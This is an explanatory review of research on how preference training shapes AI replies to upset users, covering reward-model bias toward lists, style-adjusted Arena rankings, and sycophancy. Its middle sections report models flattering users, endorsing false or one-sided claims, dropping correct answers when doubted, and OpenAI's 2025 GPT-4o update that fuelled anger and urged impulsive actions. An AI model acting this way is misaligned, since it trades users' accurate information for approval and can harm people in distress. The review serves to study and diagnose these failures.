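In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) measured how easily a reward model learns to prefer lists. They deleted the samples that contained lists from UltraFeedback, a collection of replies that GPT-4 had scored, and trained a reward model on the rest. They then tested it on 200 pairs of replies that were identical except that one had its list formatting removed. It preferred the list 51% of the time, which is close to chance.

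Then they added a few pairs in which the list always won. When these pairs made up 0.14% of the data, the reward model preferred the list in 71.5% of the test pairs. The rate rose to 77.5% at 0.7% and 79.5% at 1.4%. The collection had 71,600 pairs before any were deleted for formatting, so 0.14% is at most about 100 pairs.

Training a chat model on these rewards strengthened the habit. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B already used many lists and a lot of bold text, and DPO increased this formatting with all four reward models tested, including the one trained without lists.

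In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary DPO, which used one fixed batch of replies, with methods in which the chat model keeps writing new replies for the reward model to score. One round of repeated DPO on 20,000 prompts produced about as much formatting as ordinary DPO on 60,000, and later rounds produced more. PPO, the algorithm used in early RLHF projects, also produced more formatting than ordinary DPO. Zhang and colleagues explain that a model can add a list much more easily than it can improve its advice, so repeated scoring favours lists.

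These experiments used small models from 2024, and the researchers planted the bias deliberately. They also found that preference training doesn't always produce a bias towards lists. Seven existing preference models chose the list between 50% and 93.5% of the time. The model at 50% was a version of Zephyr, the chat model that the EmPO researchers later trained on empathetic dialogues. Its developers had used DPO on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scored helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following separately. Zhang and colleagues suggest that formatting sways separate scores less than it sways a single overall judgement.

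Developers can also repair a biased reward model. Zhang and colleagues trained one to produce separate scores for quality and formatting, and penalised any correlation between the quality score and the number of list items. This reduced the preference for lists from 92.5% to 54% without making the model less accurate on a standard test. But a reward model that is neutral about lists in every context would not train the chat model to treat the two tenants differently, so both would get lists as often as the starting model sent them.

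### People like lists too

If reward models scored lists much higher than people do, the reward model could explain the reply to the student. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested whether they do, using 100 questions from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer with more structure, and then rewrote that version to remove the structure, so both versions in each pair were rewrites. (In place of the instruction to remove structure, the appendix prints one to remove agreeable language, presumably a copying error.) Three paid annotators judged each pair, and the study used the majority judgment.

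Four reward models preferred the structured answer 89.5% of the time on average, and people preferred it about as often. The reward models disagreed with the majority on roughly 15% of pairs, the lowest rate among the five features studied. Reward models and people differed much more on length. Reward models preferred a padded answer in 60.1% of pairs, while people did so in only 33.7%.

The reward models had therefore learned the preference for lists fairly accurately. When Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained them on extra pairs of answers in which the structured one lost, the models' preference for structure fell by 10 percentage points, and their disagreement with people rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. That rise is within the margin of error for 100 pairs, but the result gives no reason to think reward models should value lists less on questions like these.

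However, the researchers kept only single sentences that ended in a question mark, and their example is "What are the health benefits of regular exercise?" Their filter would have excluded the student's message, which isn't a question, and the tenant's, which runs to several sentences. An annotator who wants the benefits of exercise in a list might be appalled to get a list after a bereavement. Unless the preference data include enough messages from people in distress, a reward model can only generalise from questions like the one about exercise.

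### Lists, length and votes

Chatbot Arena's votes cover a much wider range of conversations. In *Does style matter?*, the group that ran the site estimated how much of a model's ranking came from the look of its answers. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) uses the Bradley-Terry model with extra terms for style:

$$p=\sigma\Big(s_A-s_B+\sum_j g_j z_j\Big)$$

Here $p$ is the probability that a visitor votes for model A over model B, and $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the strengths of the two models. For each feature $j$, such as length or the number of list items, $z_j$ is the relative difference between the two answers on that feature, rescaled so that features are comparable, and $g_j$ is the weight estimated from the votes. The ranking uses only the strengths.

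Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, repeated the exercise in April 2025 with terms for emoji and tone. The main weights were:

| Feature | 2024, length and formatting | 2024, formatting only | 2025, with tone and emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | not included | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | 0.020 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.044 | 0.029 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 | 0.014 |
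| Very positive tone | not included | not included | 0.029 |

On Chatbot Arena, one unit of extra length raises a model's chance of beating an equally strong model from 50% to 56%, while one unit of extra list items raises it only to 51%. Leaving length out of the calculation more than triples the weight for lists. Much of the apparent appeal of lists therefore seems to arise because answers with lists tend to be long.

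This could be another reason for the six suggestions in OpenAI's example. If raters reward thorough answers, a model will learn to cover more points, and a list is a convenient way to set them out. The model could then send lists to upset people even if no rater preferred the list format itself.

Chatbot Arena voters can favor longer answers even though the annotators disliked padded ones, because the padding in that experiment added words without information, whereas a longer answer on Chatbot Arena often contains more information. LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis is observational and can't separate the effect of length from the effect of substance.

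After the adjustment, Grok-2 mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Developers who wanted a high place in the unadjusted ranking had good reason to train models to give long, heavily formatted answers.

Other rankings now make similar corrections. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a ranking that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, Chatbot Arena's successor added corrections in May 2026 for biases in a new set of votes towards the answer on the left and towards models from the company whose model wrote the earlier replies in the conversation.

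An adjusted ranking is fairer to a model that answers briefly, but it doesn't measure how well a model reads emotion. The formula gives lists a single weight across all conversations, so a list that helps someone with a tax return counts the same as one that annoys a widow. Tone has the same problem, because the model that labelled it for the 2025 analysis was told to ignore the user's messages. It gave a cheerful reply the same label whether the user had announced a wedding or a miscarriage.

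### A base model with more formatting than its assistant

In one small comparison, however, an instruction-tuned model used less formatting than its base model. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, asked the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B to write ten essays each, of about 1,000 words, on everyday topics. The base model produced a total of 28 headings, bullet points, numbered items and pieces of bold text, and the instruction-tuned model produced 5.

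The base model must have learned this formatting before RLHF, from pretraining text full of web pages with headings and bullet points. In this case, later training seems to have made formatting rarer. That fits the view that pretraining supplies a range of possible replies and later training selects among them.

The comparison doesn't support a much stronger conclusion than that. Each bullet point counts separately, so one or two essays with long lists could account for most of the 28. The result also depends on the set-up. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B produced about 0.5 features per 1,000 words when Freeburg ran a compressed copy on his own computer, but 1.9 in the main experiment, where he asked hosted versions of twelve models for similar essays. Both figures are below the base model's 3.4, but the difference is about half as large with the hosted version.

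Freeburg explicitly uses "RLHF" as shorthand for everything that happens after pretraining. Meta changed several things at once between the first and last versions, including the example replies that the model learned to imitate, so comparing the two doesn't show which change reduced the formatting.

Essays are written in paragraphs, so a model that has learned to follow instructions will write fewer lists when someone asks for an essay. It may write more when someone asks for advice. That would explain why Zhang and colleagues found so much formatting in the closely related Llama 3 8B, which they tested on a general set of questions and instructions. A model might treat a distressed message such as "I don't know what to do" as a request for advice and answer with a list, or it might treat the message as the start of a conversation.

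Counting lists in replies to distressed messages at each of Olmo 3's checkpoints would show which training stage made lists more common, though only for Olmo's raters and data. A different reward can make them less common. In RLVER, rewards from simulated users who disliked structured advice moved Qwen towards ordinary conversation.

### Losing the list without reading the message

Developers can remove lists without improving a model's understanding of users. In his main experiment, Freeburg repeated each essay request with an added instruction to write flowing prose and avoid headings, bullet points, bold text and lists. Eleven of the twelve models then produced none of this formatting, including two that had produced none without the instruction. GPT-4o, one of the eleven, went from 5.4 formatting features per 1,000 words to none. The twelfth model, Claude Haiku 3.5, dropped from 5.4 to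 0.9. A developer could put a similar rule in the instructions a model receives before every conversation, or limit it to messages that mention sadness or fear. The limited rule would need some recognition of emotion, but a list of keywords might be enough.

Penalising length can have much the same effect. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) subtracts a fixed amount $\omega$ from the reward for each of the $|y|$ tokens in a reply, so $r(x,y)$ becomes $r(x,y)-\omega|y|$ in the formula for the optimum. Suppose a model chooses between a conversational reply of 50 tokens and a list of 250, and raters like them equally. With $\omega=0.005$ and $\beta=0.5$, the odds of the short reply rise by a factor of $\exp(2)$, about 7.4. If the model gave the short reply 30% of the time before, it now gives it 76% of the time. The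 penalty depends only on length, so this happens whether the user is heartbroken or asking about space exploration.

Some upset users want steps, and numbered steps can be easier to follow when one is frightened. If a rule against lists in emotional conversations makes the model name the papers for the tenant's hearing in a gentle paragraph, the tenant has to pick them out while getting ready to leave. The same rule could easily look like greater sensitivity to someone comparing the old and new replies to a student who has failed a test.

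## The case that training rewards warmth and agreement instead

People who are upset usually like to be comforted, and they often like to hear that they are right. If developers train a model to win approval, both preferences will shape its replies. On the third view, most of the apparent progress in reading emotions comes from the model catering to these preferences. The replies feel attuned to users but may serve them worse.

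Suppose the tenant adds that her landlord is evicting her out of spite, and mentions that she is three months behind with the rent. "That would frighten anyone" is emotional validation, because it tells her that her fear makes sense. "He clearly has it in for you" is endorsement, because it accepts her account of his motives. She may well prefer the endorsement at the time, but agreeing with her is sycophancy if she needs a correction or a caution. If it stops her from ringing the landlord to propose a repayment plan, she could lose the flat.

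Unlike a habit of writing lists, a habit of agreeing affects each user's replies differently. A model that endorses whatever its users believe will tell the tenant that her landlord is spiteful and tell the landlord, if he asks, that she is irresponsible. In the formula for the reward, a preference for such replies belongs in $c(x,y)$, the term for how well the reply fits the message. Training on a reward that depends on context can therefore make the replies to two users very different without making the model better at reading emotion, because the replies may only be following each user's opinion.

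### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described something like this happening to ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o that it hoped would make ChatGPT's default personality more intuitive. The updated model flattered people. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admits that the model also ended up "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April to limit the effect, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

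OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which produced replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". In the second, from 2 May, it wrote that the update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data, and that each had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

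Someone who clicks thumbs-up has usually seen only one reply and can't yet know how the advice will turn out. He is also judging a reply about himself, and if he has just read that his anger at his brother is justified, he is unlikely to rate it neutrally.

But OpenAI's explanation also counts against a simple version of the third view. If the primary reward had been restraining sycophancy, then reinforcement learning can reduce sycophancy as well as increase it, depending on what it rewards. OpenAI doesn't say what made up the primary signal. It also calls its assessment early, and neither account includes an experiment in which the company retrained the model without the thumbs data.

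Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy to check this. It launched the update because of the users' approval, and later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up clicks and side-by-side preferences, among other things. This is much the same approval that the new reward had trained the model to win, so a model that had learned to flatter would do well on such a test.

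### How much raters prefer agreement

If people reward agreement, the comparisons that developers train on should contain evidence of it. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for it in three datasets. These were HH-RLHF, from Anthropic's early project; votes from Chatbot Arena; and Community Alignment, for which annotators in five countries chose among four replies.

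The researchers, most of them at Meta, did not count all agreement as sycophancy, since a user may be right. Their model judge first gives each claim in the user's message a label such as valid, invalid, contested or unverifiable, then rates the reply from 0, a strong challenge to the claim, to 6, explicit validation of it. If the reply fails to challenge a claim that warrants correction, the judge records inappropriate agreement. Its verdicts matched the majority of three human labellers on 275 of 299 examples, and a panel of experts on 92.9% of another 99.

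The net margin in this table is the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred reply was more agreeable than the other, minus the percentage in which it was less so:

| Claims in the user's message | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
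| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found little evidence that raters generally like flattery. In HH-RLHF, raters favoured agreement most when the user was right, and only slightly when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, which is roughly what one would want. In Community Alignment, raters had almost no preference either way.

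Chatbot Arena is the exception, which matters here because upset people often make moral and interpersonal claims, such as who behaved badly or who owes an apology. Its voters were users judging replies to their own messages, like the people who clicked thumbs-up in ChatGPT, whereas HH-RLHF's crowdworkers were playing a user's part. This could explain why only Arena's voters so clearly preferred agreement with invalid moral claims, though the three collections also differ in their conversations and in the models that wrote the replies. The table includes only groups of more than 100 comparisons. With 100, the standard error would be 6 or 7 points, which is too small to explain a margin of 23.4 but large enough to make −2.3 indistinguishable from zero.

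A weak preference can have a large effect after training. Among HH-RLHF and Arena pairs whose replies differed in agreeability, raters chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time. If the replies differed in no other way, that would imply a reward gap of 0.36. For a model that initially agreed half the time, the formula for the optimum then gives an agreement rate of 67% with $\beta=0.5$ and 97% with $\beta=0.1$. But the replies do differ in other ways, and raters may have chosen the more agreeable one because it was better informed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined the labels but did not train a model on them, so the size of the real effect is unknown.

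Raters also preferred validating replies more strongly when the user seemed closed to disagreement, and finished models behave similarly. The researchers sent 14 models a set of 3,298 messages written by a language model to invite agreement. The models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of the messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, but only 14.0% of those from users who seemed open to it. To do this, a model has to pick up what the user wants to hear, so in that sense it reads the emotional context correctly. But it then withholds correction from the people presumably least likely to look for it elsewhere.

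### Rubrics that reward support

Developers who use a model judge in place of human raters have to tell it what to reward, and those instructions can lead it to reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write a rubric, or set of grading criteria, for each of 20 values such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. Their request did not mention sycophancy, but some of the rubrics encouraged it. The supportiveness rubric rewarded replies that "validate" the user's views, and the social harmony rubric rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

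Each value also had a second rubric that rewarded its opposite. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct separately with each of the 40 rubrics, using GRPO for 1,000 steps, then measured how often it agreed inappropriately on their test messages. The rate averaged 39.88% for models trained to show the values and 36.93% for those trained to show the opposites, a gap of 2.95 percentage points. Supportiveness had the largest gap, 5.98 points. The average gap grew from 0.34 points after 10 steps to 1.66 after 500, and it might have kept growing with training beyond 1,000 steps.

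Comparing opposites overstates the effect a developer would get by simply adding a value to a judge's instructions. With a neutral judge, the rate was 37.89%, only 2 points lower than with the rubrics that rewarded the values. The researchers also picked these 20 values from 3,602 because judges seemed likely to favour sycophantic replies when applying them. For 20 values drawn at random, some gaps were positive and others negative. The experiment shows that a kind-sounding instruction can make a small model more sycophantic, but not how often this happens in commercial training.

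Rewarding the opposite of a kind value does not reliably prevent inappropriate agreement either. The model trained to suppress empathy still agreed inappropriately more often than the average with a neutral judge.

### Agreement before preference training

If rewards were the only cause of agreement, models would start to agree too readily only after preference-based training. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested this on 13 checkpoints from five open model families. They gave each checkpoint multiple-choice questions, sometimes with a wrong suggestion such as "I think the answer is B". In other trials, they let the model answer first and then replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right."

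Every base model already leaned towards an answer suggested in the question, and gave more weight to a professor's suggestion than to an unreliable stranger's, so pretraining supplies some of the tendency to defer. But the three base models that the researchers could test in conversation mostly kept their answers after an objection, while every later checkpoint gave in more often than its base. On the 20% of questions where a model had been least certain, most of the released models dropped a correct answer more than half the time.

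This behaviour was already present after SFT, before any preference training. Preference training then had opposite effects in two model families. In Tülu 3, which starts from a Llama base model, the SFT checkpoint showed the behaviour most often and DPO reduced it. In OLMo 2, it increased at each stage, from SFT through DPO to the released model. Yao and colleagues can't identify which factor caused the difference, but the contrast fits OpenAI's claim that one reward had restrained sycophancy while another encouraged it.

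The questions were factual, and nobody in these conversations was upset. A model that drops a correct answer when someone merely doubts it seems unlikely to hold firm against a crying tenant, but the experiment did not test that.

### Warmth as the training target

A model could in principle be very warm without ever endorsing a falsehood. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) investigated whether warmth and agreement are so easy to separate in practice. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies, and had GPT-4o rewrite each reply to sound warmer while keeping its exact meaning and facts. They then trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies: two sizes of Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Mistral Small, Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4o itself.

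The warm models made more mistakes than the originals on all four sets of questions. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points for medical questions, 8.4 for common falsehoods, 5.4 for conspiracy theories and 4.9 for trivia. The average increase was 7.43 points, after adjustment for differences between models and tasks. The original error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, so this was a large increase, about 60% in relative terms.

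They also added sentences to the questions. Some expressed a feeling or an attitude towards the model, and others stated a false belief. The average gap between warm and original models varied with what they added:

| Added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 |
| Any emotion | 8.87 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration for or deference to the model | 5.24 |
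| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In the abstract, Ibrahim and colleagues put the increase at 10 to 30 percentage points. None of these averages is above 12.1, so the upper part of that range must describe particular models and conditions. The Oxford Internet Institute's press release (2026) reports the range as "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes", which confuses percentage points with a relative increase. The preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), also gives an average of 7.43 points. It calls the gap for sad users nearly double the usual one because it compares 11.9 with a baseline of 6.8. The later version uses 7.43 as the baseline and gives an increase of 60%.

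In an example from the *Nature* article, a user says he has been feeling down, asks whether the Earth is flat and adds that he thinks it is. The warm model says it is sorry to hear he feels that way and tells him he is right. The sympathy is appropriate, but a sad user needs a correct answer as much as anyone else. Warmth training did make the models' replies more sensitive to emotion, but the effect was to make them less accurate when the user was sad.

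Some of the errors occurred when the user wasn't seeking comfort. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute, a user asks whether the Moon landings were authentic, without expressing a feeling or an opinion. The original model says yes and calls the evidence overwhelming, while the warm one avoids contradicting anyone by saying that there are "lots of differing opinions out there".

### Was warmth the cause?

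Any further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several controls. The warm models did about as well as the originals on general knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They refused harmful requests at similar rates. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

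The most important control was to train models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style. The researchers did this with Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o, though the preprint covers only the first two. The effect of cold training on the error rate ranged from a 3-point increase to a 13-point decrease, depending on the model and condition. Cold models were more accurate than warm ones in all conditions, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of them. Telling the original models to be warm, without training them, also tended to increase errors, but the effect was smaller and less consistent.

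All of this training was SFT, with no comparisons or reward model. The experiment therefore tests what happens when a developer deliberately trains for warmth, but not whether RLHF also trains for it. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that raters may reward warmth over correctness, but they did not test this.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the cold control was not enough. They built a similar dataset from the same source, with 15,870 conversations, and trained three models of about 8 billion parameters each. One version of every model imitated warm rewrites, and another imitated ChatGPT's original replies with no change of tone. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were as follows:

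| Test and training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | DeepSeek-R1 (small version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common falsehoods, original tone | −9 | −9 | −3 |
| Common falsehoods, warm | −9 | −6 | −2 |
| Trivia, original tone | −2 | −5 | −14 |
| Trivia, warm | −6 | −9 | −5 |
| Medicine, original tone | −2 | −3 | −10 |
| Medicine, warm | −3 | −4 | −9 |

Training without added warmth did about as much harm as warm training. Shi and colleagues blame the training conversations, which are long and varied, unlike the short factual questions in the tests.

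The two studies conflict less than the title suggests. The cold control used models with at least 32 billion parameters, and a small model may lose accuracy after almost any retraining, as Llama 8B did on the knowledge test in the Oxford study. Shi and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions for falsehoods and medicine, which left models no room to soften the truth, whereas the Oxford researchers let models answer in their own words. On trivia, which both studies tested with open answers, warm training did more harm than tone-neutral training in two of the three models, though only by 4 points on 500 questions. Warmth probably caused errors in the larger models, but in the smallest ones its effect is hard to separate from that of retraining.

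### Training warmth and accuracy together

Those who expect preference training to improve emotional reading can accept the Oxford results but attribute them to a training target that didn't reward accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues themselves suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on replies that disagree warmly, such as those of skilled therapists.

Shi and colleagues assembled 4,803 examples that resembled their tests and had GPT-4o answer each prompt twice. One set of answers was warm throughout. The other was direct for mathematics and law, firm where a user invited flattery, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support.

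With this data, even the models trained on uniformly warm answers lost at most 3 points on the tests of trivia, falsehoods and medicine, so a model can become warmer without losing much knowledge. But uniform warmth lowered the three models' scores by 23, 9 and 13 points on MASK, an honesty test that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts the beliefs it otherwise states. The versions with varied tone scored higher than the uniformly warm ones for all three models, and Qwen's beat its original score by 20 points. Contradicting one's own beliefs under pressure is closer to endorsement than getting a trivia question wrong, so the MASK results support the Oxford researchers more than the paper's title implies.

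Training with varied tone did not consistently make replies sound more empathetic. For Qwen, five of six automatic evaluators scored the trained model lower than the original. But many of the questions had factual answers, which the model was trained to give directly, so a lower score there isn't necessarily a fault. A greater weakness is that Shi and colleagues chose the tone for each example by its source dataset rather than by the message itself. The tenant's message is both a legal question and a plea for support, and this rule doesn't specify how to combine the two.

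Only one of Shi and colleagues' experiments used reinforcement learning, which is closer to RLHF. They rewarded Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct mainly for empathy, with additional terms for length and quality. The model became more empathetic, but its factual recall and honesty got worse and it became slightly more sycophantic. They call this result preliminary because it came from a single run with one model. It is still a reason for caution about RLVER, which started from the same model and used checks for side effects that would not have detected a loss of honesty.

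Other evidence suggests that a model can become warmer without becoming more agreeable. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models a short description of the user, such as their age, job and personality. A model judge found more emotional validation in the replies. The description also led the models to challenge users' framing of a problem more often when users asked for personal advice. It made no clear difference to how the models assigned responsibility when users who had behaved badly asked whether they were at fault. In debates, though, it made the models more open to the user's position.

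Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a description of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 of their models, by 7 points on average. This seems to conflict with Kelley and Riedl's result, but Kelley and Riedl assigned their descriptions at random, while these matched the people whose views the messages expressed. Descriptions of someone else had little effect. General information about a user may make a model kinder, but the model becomes more likely to agree when the information indicates what that user is inclined to believe. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini, so a strong tendency to agree with a familiar user is not inevitable.

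The problem persists in current models. *FIGS* (2026) reports tests of eight, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in conversations of several turns. With ordinary instructions, the models were often sycophantic but rarely cold, and seven of the eight failed to give appropriate validation in at most 5.5% of the conversations that called for it. An instruction to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in every model, but it also made seven of them fail more often to validate users who deserved it. About half of these new failures were severe. The researchers also tested four models with a version of the instruction that explicitly allowed warmth, and two still became worse at validation.

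## What human raters notice and what they miss

Most claims that a model has become better at reading emotions rely on human judgements both to train the model and to show that the training worked. If raters overlook a fault, the reward won't discourage it and the evaluation won't reveal it. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o went wrong in roughly this way, because the company trained the model partly on users' approval and then decided to launch it because users liked it.

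Raters notice different things depending on who they are. The tenant who wrote the message knows what she wanted and whether the reply made her feel better, but not whether her landlord would accept a repayment plan. A bystander who reads the exchange afterwards, as InstructGPT's contractors mostly did, has to guess what she wanted and doesn't share her fear. A clinically trained rater also has to guess, but knows more about which replies tend to help people in the tenant's position. Papers often report all of these judgements as "human evaluation".

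### How far users, bystanders and experts agree

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, compared raters on 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. Three experts and a larger number of crowdworkers answered questions about the replies, 21 in all across four datasets. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa,

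$$\kappa=1-\frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{chance}}}$$

where $D_{\text{observed}}$ is the average squared distance between two raters' scores for the same conversation, and $D_{\text{chance}}$ is the distance one would expect if their scores were unrelated. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0.

The median kappa was 0.58 between experts and 0.33 between crowdworkers and experts, although the paper's discussion section gives the second figure as 0.20. Crowdworkers also gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one conversation, the supporter says that "we all wish things were different". The experts counted this as dismissing the other person's feelings, because it treats the trouble as something everyone has. One crowdworker agreed with them, but three others counted it as validation, as encouragement to say more and as a sign of understanding.

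Expertise helps raters most with features they can point to in the text. The experts agreed well on whether a reply contained practical advice (0.77) or encouraged the person to say more (0.69). They agreed much less on whether it communicated an understanding of the person's experiences and feelings (0.29), the question closest to reading emotions.

For one dataset, Kumar and colleagues also had ratings from the people who had asked for support. On six questions about how the reply made them feel, these users agreed more with the crowdworkers (kappa 0.33) than with the experts (0.11). The researchers suspect that politeness inflated both the users' and the crowdworkers' scores. That could account for much of the difference, because kappa falls when one rater is stricter than another, even if they rank the replies in the same order. But 0.33 is also low, so an outside rater's score is a poor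 guide to how the user felt.

### Soothing, reframing and endorsing

A single score for empathy or helpfulness can't show which part of a reply the rater liked. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, therefore divided emotional support into nine behaviours and scored each separately. A factor analysis, which finds behaviours that tend to occur together, sorted them into three groups. The replies to the tenant are invented:

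| Group | Behaviours | A reply to the tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Soothe | Validating feelings, calming the person, affirming their worth | "That would frighten anyone, and you don't have to solve it all today." |
| Reframe | Offering another interpretation, explaining a common reaction, disputing a judgement of blame | "He may need the rent to pay his own mortgage." |
| Endorse | Agreeing about other people's motives or about blame, raising the emotional intensity | "He clearly has it in for you." |

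The framework classes emotional validation as soothing, which it treats separately from endorsement. Endorsing and soothing were almost uncorrelated in the data (0.04), so you can't tell from a reply's comforting tone whether it also takes the user's side.

The researchers took 2,991 posts from four Reddit forums, two for venting and two for seeking advice. They left out posts containing words such as "vent" or "advice", so that the model would have to infer the purpose from the rest of the text. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, answered every post once without extra instructions, once as the writer's close friend, and once as the writer's licensed therapist. Two model judges, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, decided whether each behaviour was present and, if so, rated its strength from 1 to 4. Both judges scored 8,930 replies.

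Soothing and reframing behaviours were common, each appearing in 68% to 93% of replies, while endorsing behaviours appeared in 19% to 40%. The next table shows how the two roles changed the replies, in standard deviations (SD) of each score:

| Compared with no instruction | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close friend | +0.35 | −0.08 | +0.21 |
| Licensed therapist | +0.48 | +0.22 | −0.10 |

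Playing either a friend or a therapist made the model more soothing, but it took the user's side more often as a friend and less often as a therapist. As a friend, it stated uncertain motives or outcomes as fact more often than it did as a therapist (by 13 percentage points) and agreed with the user about blame more often (by 7 points). It didn't raise the emotional intensity any more as a friend than as a therapist, so most of the extra side-taking came in a measured tone. After adjustment for reply length, the gap in side-taking between the two roles grew from 0.31 to 0.43 standard deviations. The gap in soothing was no longer reliable, so the model may have been more soothing as a therapist mainly because its replies were longer.

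Replies were also 0.58 SD more soothing and 0.31 SD more endorsing when the poster was venting than when the poster wanted advice. The gap in endorsement was still 0.23 SD after adjustment for length, topic, negative emotion and conflict with other people. The model had no label showing who was venting, so this is a kind of sensitivity to context. The extra comfort seems right for those users, but whether the extra endorsement was right depends on whether their accounts were fair, which the study did not assess.

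Chi and colleagues also analysed the language of 14,040 people who had posted in both venting and advice forums. The same people used more all-or-nothing language when they vented and more tentative language when they asked for advice. This gives some reason to worry, because the model endorsed users most when they were probably stating their case in its most absolute form. Models in the preference-data study similarly agreed more with users who seemed closed to disagreement.

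### What lay raters detected

The researchers then tested whether people could see these differences. Two raters from a university counselling programme independently scored 60 of the replies. Another 94 American adults without that training each read one post with its three replies, scored the same nine behaviours, and rated how helpful and desirable each reply was. About three of these adults judged each reply.

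| Measure | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the two experts (kappa) | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Reliability of one lay rater | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Behaviours both experts saw that lay raters also saw | 86% | 67% | 60% |
| Behaviours both experts ruled out that lay raters also ruled out | 59% | 80% | 86% |

The reliability in the second row is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from the replies rather than the raters. For endorsement it is 0.08, so one person's score is a very weak measure of the reply. Averaging three raters' scores would raise the reliability only to about 0.21, and in HH-RLHF a single crowdworker made each comparison.

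The last two rows compare the experts with a majority vote of the lay raters. The lay raters detected 18 of 30 instances of endorsing, or 60% (95% confidence interval 42% to 75%). Chi and colleagues conclude that ordinary evaluation has a blind spot for endorsement.

The table suggests a slightly different explanation. Lay raters missed more endorsement than soothing, but they also raised fewer false alarms about it. Signal detection theory combines the two rates into one measure of how well someone separates presence from absence:

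$$d'=\Phi^{-1}(\text{share detected})+\Phi^{-1}(\text{share correctly ruled out})$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a percentage into the matching point on a normal curve. The result is about 1.3 for all three groups. By this measure, lay raters recognised endorsement as well as they recognised soothing, but they were more reluctant to report endorsement. Clearer instructions might reduce this reluctance, but one set of crowdworkers in Kumar and colleagues' study still didn't match the experts after an hour of training.

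Lay raters in ordinary preference collection have a harder task, because they are asked only which reply is better, not to look for endorsement. Their average helpfulness ratings, on a scale from 0 to 4, were 2.73 for the model without instructions, 2.87 for the friend role and 2.78 for the therapist role. Raters could tell the roles apart to some extent, identifying the right one 48% of the time when guessing would give 33%, but they didn't clearly favour the friend or the therapist.

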